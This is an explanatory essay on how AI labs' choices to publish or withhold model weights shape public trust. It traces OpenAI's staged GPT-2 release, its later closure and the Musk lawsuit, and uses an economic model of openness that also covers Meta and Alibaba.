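# How AI labs' decisions to open or withhold their models affect trust in them

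## What can an AI lab keep open or closed, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the best known. After training a model, a lab has to decide who may use it, on what terms, and how much of the material behind it to publish. Some labs let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own computers and sell access. Labs also keep some models for internal use only.

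Labs give business reasons, safety reasons, or both for opening or withholding their models. Outsiders can rarely see enough to check these reasons, so they must decide how far to take the lab's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group advising California's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It also found that verifying is hard because AI companies disclose too little about where they get their data, how they test models before release, and what happens after release.

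### What a model consists of

The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. The lab produces the weights by running software, called training code, on training data, the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Documentation describes the weights, code and data, and usually includes a system card, in which the lab reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

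In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, sorted these parts into three groups by their use to outsiders. The groups are the model itself, the parts that help people analyse its risks (such as training data and test results), and the parts that help them build a copy (such as training code and settings). The groups overlap, because nobody can rebuild the same model without the original training data, even if they have every other part.

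A licence sets the legal terms, so a lab can publish a model's weights and still forbid some uses of them. Readers learn little from the word "open" unless they also know which parts the lab has published, and to whom.

### The levels of release

**Fully open.** On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, released Olmicro, a family of five small language models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the models, the training data and code, the test results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Outsiders can see when a particular ability first appeared, or restart the training from any snapshot. They can also search the training data to check whether a test's questions were in it. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight graphics chips, so a modest university group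 could repeat the work and compare results.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an **open-weight** model. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and the company's own licence. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model like this, retrain it and study its inner workings. They can also weaken or remove its safety controls, as Solaiman warned of downloadable models in general. But they cannot tell from the weights which data the lab used.

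The timing of a release also affects what outsiders can check. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog in October 2026, it made the model available immediately through its own apps and paid service, and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that until the weights were released, "open-weight" described only an intention, and nobody outside the company could check the model's test scores. Moonshot did later release the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

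**Paid access.** Software developers use most commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to the lab's computers and returns the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, a current example, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A token is a word or a piece of one. Outsiders can ask the model as many questions as they can afford and score its answers.

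They are testing a service, though, not the bare model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) disclosed this and reported that it happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Without that disclosure, a tester could have mistaken the weaker model's answers for Fable's.

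**Restricted access.** Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but lacks Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved may use it. At this level, what outsiders can check depends on whom the lab lets in. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the company had reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. It was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

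**Internal use only.** In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. Outsiders can neither query these models nor examine the weaknesses. They depend on the two labs, and on whatever the government chooses to add, for the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. At the most closed end of Solaiman's scale, outsiders do not know that the model exists.

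Solaiman's scale has six levels because it separates simple chat pages from APIs and includes staged release, in which a lab publishes a model in steps and studies the effects of each. Staged release is better seen as a timetable, since the model passes through several levels. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, meaning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch. A lab can't call back weights that others have already copied, but it can shut down a service. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models on government orders.

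People also need suitable hardware to run a model they are permitted to use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the graphics chips alone for running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, cost at least $200,000 in early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters. Few people who are free to inspect it can afford to do so on their own machines, and the rest have to rely on a company that runs it for them.

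### Commercial openness and safety-motivated closure

Commercial openness means releasing a model's weights because it helps the lab's business, for instance by drawing software developers to its paid products. Safety-motivated closure means withholding or restricting a model and giving safety as the reason, whether or not that was the real reason.

Other combinations are possible. A lab can keep a model closed purely to protect its income, or take safety measures within an open release. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material from the model's training data before it published the weights.

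A single decision can have both safety and commercial motives. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two paid products. The company warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage. It therefore sold the general public a version with safeguards and limited the other to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic wrote that it had set the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Safety explains why there were two versions, while the wish to have a product on the market soon helps explain why Anthropic did not wait for better safeguards.

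Withheld documents raise the same difficulty. Solaiman noted that labs may withhold training code and technical details to guard against competitors, protect intellectual property or prevent misuse. Withholding the same file can serve all three purposes, so an outsider who sees only that it was withheld cannot tell which mattered most. A costly signal would be better evidence, meaning an act so burdensome that a lab would not take it unless it really had the motive it claims.

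### What it means to trust a lab

*Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) distinguishes between trust in an AI system's training data, in the model itself and in the people who made it. A programmer may rely every day on code that a model writes and still doubt that the company behind the model will keep customers' files private. Decisions about release most directly affect trust in the makers, because they make those decisions.

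A widely used account of this kind of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control what the other does. Mayer and colleagues had two people at work in mind, but the definition carries over to a company as the party that people trust. They argued that trust depends partly on the truster's general readiness to trust others, and partly on three perceived qualities of the other party:

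- Ability is competence in a particular field. A lab may be excellent at training models and poor at guarding customer data.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. People judge it by consistency, by what third parties report, and by whether deeds match words.

Each quality can be high while another is low. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A skilled and honest manager who feels no attachment to the employee might use a mistake the employee confided to benefit the company. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong person about the mistake.

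Alder, an invented lab, has models that write better code than any rival's. It gives free access to rural clinics that could never pay, and doesn't advertise this. In January it promises to publish the weights of every model within six months. In March it withholds a new model, saying the weights are too dangerous to publish. In May it publishes the weights of a stronger one, a week after a competitor has done the same, and doesn't mention the danger. Alder has ability and, as far as anyone can tell, benevolence, but its integrity is in doubt because nobody can work out what principle it follows.

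How much this matters depends on what a customer has at stake. If Alder changes its mind again, a student who wants help with homework loses little, but a clinic that has built its records system around the promised weights could lose a great deal.

Alder could have changed course in March and still kept its word if it had announced in January that it would withhold any model that failed a named security test, and the March model had failed it. Consistency alone is not enough, though, because someone who believes that labs owe the public their weights will not credit a lab with integrity for consistently refusing to publish any.

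Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before people have seen how the other party treats them. Most of the public stays at that stage with AI labs, which they know only from the news. A broken promise about release should therefore damage trust in a lab more among the general public than among long-standing customers. This is an inference from a theory about colleagues at work, and the 1995 paper offered the underlying idea as a proposition to test, without data to support it.

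Openness can also make trust less necessary. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own computers keeps its patients' records in the building, and the lab cannot alter the model or switch it off. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy and a stable version among the benefits of running a model locally. The hospital is less vulnerable to the lab, though it still depends on choices the lab made during training. But it doesn't necessarily trust the lab more, so even if many hospitals chose open-weight models, that alone would not show that they thought well of the makers.

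### Trust, reputation and adoption

A lab's reputation and the adoption of its models can each change without a change in trust. Reputation is what people believe about a lab, including people who have never used its products. Adoption is measured use of a model, or payment for it.

A firm of accountants might pay a lab every month because only that lab's model reads scanned invoices reliably, even though the firm's director thinks the lab breaks its promises. Staff remove clients' names before they send anything, and the firm tests a second supplier each quarter. The firm's payments count as adoption and may grow every year, but the director has made sure that the firm needs to trust the lab as little as possible. Mayer and colleagues similarly argued that people at work will cooperate with someone they distrust if they have no alternative or if other controls protect them.

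Different data measure each of these things, and each kind of data has its own gaps.

*Surveys* can measure reputation or trust, depending on the question. Asking whether people have a favourable view of a company measures its reputation. Measuring trust requires asking whether they would take a risk, such as letting the company store their medical records. Many surveys ask about neither. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 1,500 Californians in which 31% felt worried about generative AI and 27% felt optimistic. The poll measured feelings about a technology, so it can't show whether people trust one lab more than another.

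*App and payment records* measure adoption of models that labs host themselves. They show how many people installed an app, how often they opened it, and who began or cancelled a subscription, but not why. Records of consumer spending may also miss large contracts that companies sign directly with a lab.

Download counts are only a rough measure of interest in open-weight models. An automated system may download the same files hundreds of times, and a company may download them once and use them to serve a million customers.

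A researcher couldn't learn the accountants' position from any one of these sources. The researcher would need both a survey answer and a payment record from the same firm to tell the director from a satisfied customer.

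## How did OpenAI go from promising openness to withholding its models?

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By March 2023 it was selling access to its best model, GPT-4, and would not disclose even the model's size. It gave reasons for each step towards closure, citing misuse of the models at first and later also money and competition.

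### What OpenAI promised

In its founding statement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish every model it trained, so the commitment was narrower than the company's name suggests.

One phrase in the statement has also changed since the launch. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on launch day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In that copy, OpenAI wants to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the phrase is now "as possible". If the copy is faithful, readers who judge OpenAI by the current text hold it to a stricter standard than it originally set itself.

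In private, the founders expected OpenAI to become more closed. About three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, emailed Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the technology advanced, because he worried that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough computing hardware to build an unsafe AI. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

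The public learned of this exchange only in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. VentureBeat pointed out that the quotation in OpenAI's main text left out a clause in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

In OpenAI's favour, the email shows that a safety argument for closure existed years before the company had anything to sell, so OpenAI did not invent it later to protect its income. Less favourably, it shows that a founder saw openness partly as a way to attract recruits, who could not know that the company might abandon it. Still, the exchange consisted of one founder's opinion and another's one-word reply, and OpenAI had not adopted that opinion as policy.

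In 2018, OpenAI published a charter, a statement of principles, in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. The charter was public for nearly a year before OpenAI acted on that expectation.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, often coherently, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects about half its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

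OpenAI withheld the weights of the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

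OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that other researchers could rebuild the model. Withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people came to associate with GPT-2.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted a plan for a staged release and began publishing larger versions of the model, while sharing the largest ones with selected partners. It released four sizes over nine months. The last came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

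| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

### Why researchers objected

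Withholding a model broke an established custom. People in AI research expect scientists to publish the software behind a paper promptly, Toby Shevlane explained in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. This Oxford doctoral dissertation draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, conducted between 2019 and 2021. Publishing a model lets other researchers test whether it performs as well as the paper reports and build on it in their own work.

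Under this custom, researchers treat a model as a piece of scientific knowledge, even though anyone who downloads it also gets a working tool. The publishing system was not designed to make researchers weigh a model's effects on the world. When a researcher withholds a model because of those effects, colleagues may see a refusal to let them check the work. Shevlane found that people who tried to limit sharing met resistance from researchers and from the institutions they wanted to reform.

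The first reactions to GPT-2 fit this account. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction from academic language researchers was largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special because it was mainly a larger version of one OpenAI had already published. Others saw no reason for secrecy except publicity. Delip Rao, a machine-learning researcher, told The Verge that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

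The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made the most detailed complaint. It criticized how OpenAI had withheld the model, without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had not given academics access. The press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers could not test whether the alarm was justified. OpenAI had also published a list of possible harms without seriously assessing how likely they were.

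EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. With GPT-2, no maker could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF feared that other private labs would follow OpenAI's example and publish less. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model at once.

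OpenAI met some of these objections within months, though the headlines had already appeared. In May it set out a plan for further releases and began sharing the largest versions with outside partners, but it chose those partners itself.

### Who would benefit from a delay?

To work out what withholding GPT-2 would achieve, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated the cost of training the model. The earlier GPT model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Training it in a month might therefore take 80 chips, which cost about $50,000 to rent. Howard doubled this to roughly $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

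A government that wanted to interfere in a foreign election could easily pay that, but a small group trying to detect fake posts might not be able to. Howard therefore expected the delay to hinder defenders more than the most serious attackers. But the delay also gave people time to prepare, because another organisation would need at least a couple of months to rebuild the model. In computer security, publishing a flaw without warning leaves its victims no time to protect themselves, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt that habit. Howard made the case for release because few others had made it carefully, but ended undecided.

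Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman was most worried about fake public support. In an American consultation on internet rules, somebody had submitted large numbers of fake comments, but they were detectable because they followed nearly the same format. Having people write varied comments is slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 could produce them cheaply. Websites might then have to identify every user, and people could no longer speak anonymously.

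Zelikman accepted Howard's point that governments and large companies could build their own copies, and expected a public copy within months. Zelikman saw this as a reason to pass laws on how such organisations use these models, and thought OpenAI had given lawmakers some time to do so. Zelikman also thought the field would learn to make such decisions on a case where mistakes did limited damage.

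The two writers agreed on most of the facts but differed on whether a few months' delay would help the public more than it hurt the people building defences. Vanya Cohen, who helped rebuild GPT-2, later took the view that the delay did more harm than good. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text.

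OpenAI's experiments partly support Cohen. Detectors trained on text from a small version of GPT-2 did worse on text from a larger one, so defenders needed samples from the largest. OpenAI supplied some in May, when it published about 250,000 samples from each version at each setting. Text from a model retrained for a special purpose was harder to detect. In one OpenAI test, a detector based on the original model was right 76% of the time about text from a version retrained on Amazon reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Defenders needed the weights to retrain the full model themselves and practise on its text.

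### What the nine months produced

OpenAI arranged for four outside institutions to study the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes results from two of them, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The University of Oregon was still developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how easily statistical methods could detect the model's text.

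In a Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. They first showed people hand-picked continuations that GPT-2 had written for a *New York Times* article. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones, and wrote that this result made it more cautious about releasing models.

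A second study used articles that nobody had hand-picked, though a program had removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written their story.

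In November OpenAI cited these scores as a reason to release the full model, since it was barely more convincing than the version already available. That reasoning is sound for the final release, but if a lab compares each model only with the one before, it can go from a harmless model to a harmful one in small steps. The results also come only from stories based on the opening of one article about a North Korean ship.

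Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 by retraining it separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. They prompted each retrained model to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, then fed the last sentence of its output back in to generate more. The output mostly matched the ideology of the source texts, though the white-supremacist model once produced text attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes.

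An existing detector, Grover, was much worse at spotting text from the retrained models than from the original, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers therefore suggested that even a few positive results among one network's posts could justify suspicion. These small early experiments showed that the misuse was possible but didn't measure whether such propaganda would persuade anyone.

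OpenAI's best detector of machine-written text was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. If a website received a million posts and machines wrote 10,000 of them, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. About five in six of the flagged posts would be false alarms. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and it recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with evidence such as how fast an account posts.

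**Misuse.** OpenAI also watched public websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found people, mostly with little technical knowledge, talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would miss a skilled criminal group or a government, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

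OpenAI's model agreement required partners to submit their manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but the agreement did not provide for anyone else to judge those grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposed that a neutral board choose who receives early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

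### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Several organisations were similarly cautious. Hugging Face kept some models private, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages.

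In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model similar to the full GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. After that, OpenAI could slow the spread of its own weights, but it could no longer keep models of that kind from the public. It still waited until November to release the full model, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

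Researchers disagreed about the staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that the method might help with later models. Four years later, Solaiman noted that some experts still recommended staged release, though it had been controversial in 2019.

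### From misuse to competition

According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than donors would give. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors and pay them limited profits, according to a later OpenAI timeline.

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, through a paid API and did not release the weights. It gave three reasons in its announcement: sales would fund its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer. OpenAI had lost that kind of control over each version of GPT-2 when it published it. Critics who doubted the safety motive had pointed to publicity in the case of GPT-2, and with GPT-3 they could also point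 to revenue.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power it had used, and how it had assembled the training data. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI had described its method for GPT-2 even while withholding that model, but it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it was made.

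Sutskever explained the decision to The Verge that month. Competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, and safety would become more important as models grew more powerful. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, Sutskever answered that the company had been wrong, and expected that within a few years everyone would see that publishing powerful AI was unwise. (OpenAI itself returned to publishing some weights in 2025.)

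Some researchers objected more to the missing information than to the closed weights. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, which people need to know about to judge where a model is likely to fail. William Falcon, who ran the AI software company Lightning AI, could understand secrecy as a business decision, but he objected that OpenAI had published a paper of more than 90 pages that looked like academic research and did not explain how to reproduce the work.

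Sutskever's answer was unusually candid about OpenAI's motives, because a company gains little by admitting that competition comes first. It makes it less likely that OpenAI withheld its models for safety alone. But the safety concern may still have been sincere, since Sutskever had raised it privately in 2016, when OpenAI had no products.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in March 2024, then refiled the case in federal court a few months later. He had donated $38 million and argued that OpenAI had broken the understandings on which it took the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Closed models were part of the complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's lawyers called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor. But the case was mainly about OpenAI's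 change from a charity to a business. Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported.

The court dismissed Musk's case on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. A nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The judge also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that Musk could still appeal.

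Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* pointed out that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so OpenAI won without a ruling on that question. The "Yup" email makes it hard for Musk to claim that the closed models surprised him, but it doesn't weaken the same claim from researchers who joined OpenAI, or members of the public who admired it, because of the 2015 statement.

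### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

GPT-2 is easy to remember as a false alarm. OpenAI warned about its model, newspapers wrote about the apocalypse, and nine months later anyone could download the model, with no visible disaster. People who remember it this way have a reason to discount later warnings, and commentators brought GPT-2 up again in 2026 when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. But the reactions from 2019 come from a small number of outspoken researchers, so they cannot show how many people drew this lesson.

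The lesson is partly fair as a judgement of OpenAI's conduct in February 2019. The company asked people to take a danger seriously before it had published evidence that would let them assess it. The surveys, the extremism study and the monitoring results all came later, so a sceptic who wanted that evidence first was asking for something OpenAI was eventually able to provide.

The criticism is less fair as a judgement of what OpenAI predicted. The company had described possible misuse and admitted its doubts, and it released the larger versions as it found little sign of harm. The lack of visible misuse before November does not settle whether the caution was necessary, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model and its monitoring could not detect the groups most able to exploit a copy.

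GPT-2 is also a poor guide to the dangers of later models. Its main risk was that it could produce plausible text cheaply, and by Howard's estimate a determined group could rebuild it for about $100,000. A lab that withholds a model few others can build may gain much more time before others can replicate it. People can judge the lab's warning only by testing what that model can do.

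## Why do companies give model weights away, and why do some stop?

OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed partly because it needed to sell access to them. In the same years, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek also spent heavily on training models but let anyone download many of them. They could afford to because they earned most of their money elsewhere or had few paying customers to lose. Those conditions can change. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of weights, launched a closed model in April 2026, then began publishing weights again four months later.

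### What a company gains

A free model can hurt a competitor that sells a similar one. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little if the price of AI falls, while a lab that relies on subscriptions may lose a lot. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, argued that Meta used its free Llama models to lower what closed rivals could charge. But a company can also undercut its rivals without giving its model away. When Meta began selling access to a closed model in July 2026, it set a low price, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that other labs had "very high margins". The newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta could cover its costs with advertising revenue.

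Other companies sell the chips or cloud services that models need to run. A hospital that downloads free weights still has to buy or rent chips, so wider use of open-weight models can raise Nvidia's sales (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to 吕. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. But other cloud companies can usually host the same weights and collect the fees instead.

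Publishing weights can also make a model family a standard that others design for. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, though many may have no users. The people who make these models also write tools and guides, which Alibaba gets for free.

Some labs publish to attract staff. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that openness helped Meta recruit, because researchers want to work on systems that many people will use. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that year that open source was more cultural than commercial, and that it earned a company respect. In his 2016 email at OpenAI, Sutskever had also given recruitment as a reason for sharing. All three were employers, so their remarks show what companies believed about recruits, but not why anyone took a job.

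A company that has fallen behind has more reason to give its weights away, because it has few paying customers to lose and a free model brings it attention and outside testers. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reports that doubters saw Meta this way, as a latecomer to AI that wanted to blow the field open. This motive fades if the company catches up, whereas Nvidia will want to sell chips however good its own models become. Software developers who build on free weights therefore depend on the company's motive lasting, as well as on the quality of the model.

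### When openness stops paying

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) used a mathematical model with two rounds to work out when a lab should open or withhold its AI model. In the first round, a single lab sets a fee for each unit of use and chooses how open to be. A software developer then adapts the lab's model into an app. In the second round, a rival lab offers another model at a low fee, and the developer decides whether to switch.

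Openness, written η, covers anything that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In the first round, adapting the model until the app reaches quality Q costs

cQ² / (1 + η)

where c is a constant. Better apps cost more to make, and openness lowers the cost. People use the app in proportion to its quality. The software developer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the lab a fee of w, so its profit is highest when

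Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Cutting the fee or opening the model leads to a better app and more use, which benefits the lab as long as the customer stays.

By the second round, the software developer has learned from experience. A firm that runs a customer-service assistant, for example, knows which instructions the model misreads and has written tests to catch its usual mistakes. This know-how divides the cost of staying with the first lab by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the experience helps. In the basic version of the theory, the know-how is worthless with any other lab's model.

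The first lab's published tools and documents are useful with the rival's model too. They divide the cost of switching by 1 + η. If both labs charge the same low fee in the second round and are equally open by then, the software developer stays only if

kQ ≥ η

The customer's private knowledge must be worth at least as much as what the lab has given to everyone, including rivals.

The lab can choose among three plans, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to the values in one of their illustrations, where θ is 5, c is 1, the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5.

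| Value of k | Best plan | First fee | First openness | First app quality | Customer's later choice | Lab's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Stays | 9.49 |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost the lab too much, so it opens its model completely, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. When the weight on experience rises to 0.20, the customer is just worth keeping. The lab then cuts openness by more than three quarters to avoid helping its rival, which makes the app worse. At 0.26, experience gives the customer such a strong reason to stay that the lab does better with a low fee and a fairly open model, because both encourage the customer to use the model and gain that experience.

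A lab may close its models because its customers have become worth keeping, without any change in its view of the dangers. It can also open them again later for the same commercial reason.

A law that required full openness could backfire in the last case. The lab could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise the first fee to 2.5. The app's quality would fall from 5.42 to 3.13 in the first round and rise only from 13.55 to 14.06 in the second. The sum of all three firms' profits and the benefit to users would fall by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap is narrow here, since the same law would raise the total at a k of 0.25, and it can disappear if some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

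Nobody has yet measured k for a real product. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one lab's model, then comparing the cost of new tasks on that model and on a rival's. Their theory assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, and it leaves out safety, recruitment and advertising income. The theory fits Alibaba, which publishes weights and sells hosting, better than it fits Meta in the Llama years, when Meta did not depend on fees from its models.

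### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark

In February 2023, Meta at first gave Llama's weights only to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta lost control of who had them. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which businesses could use as well. By then outsiders had shown how much they would do with the leaked weights, but it is not clear that the leak changed Meta's plans.

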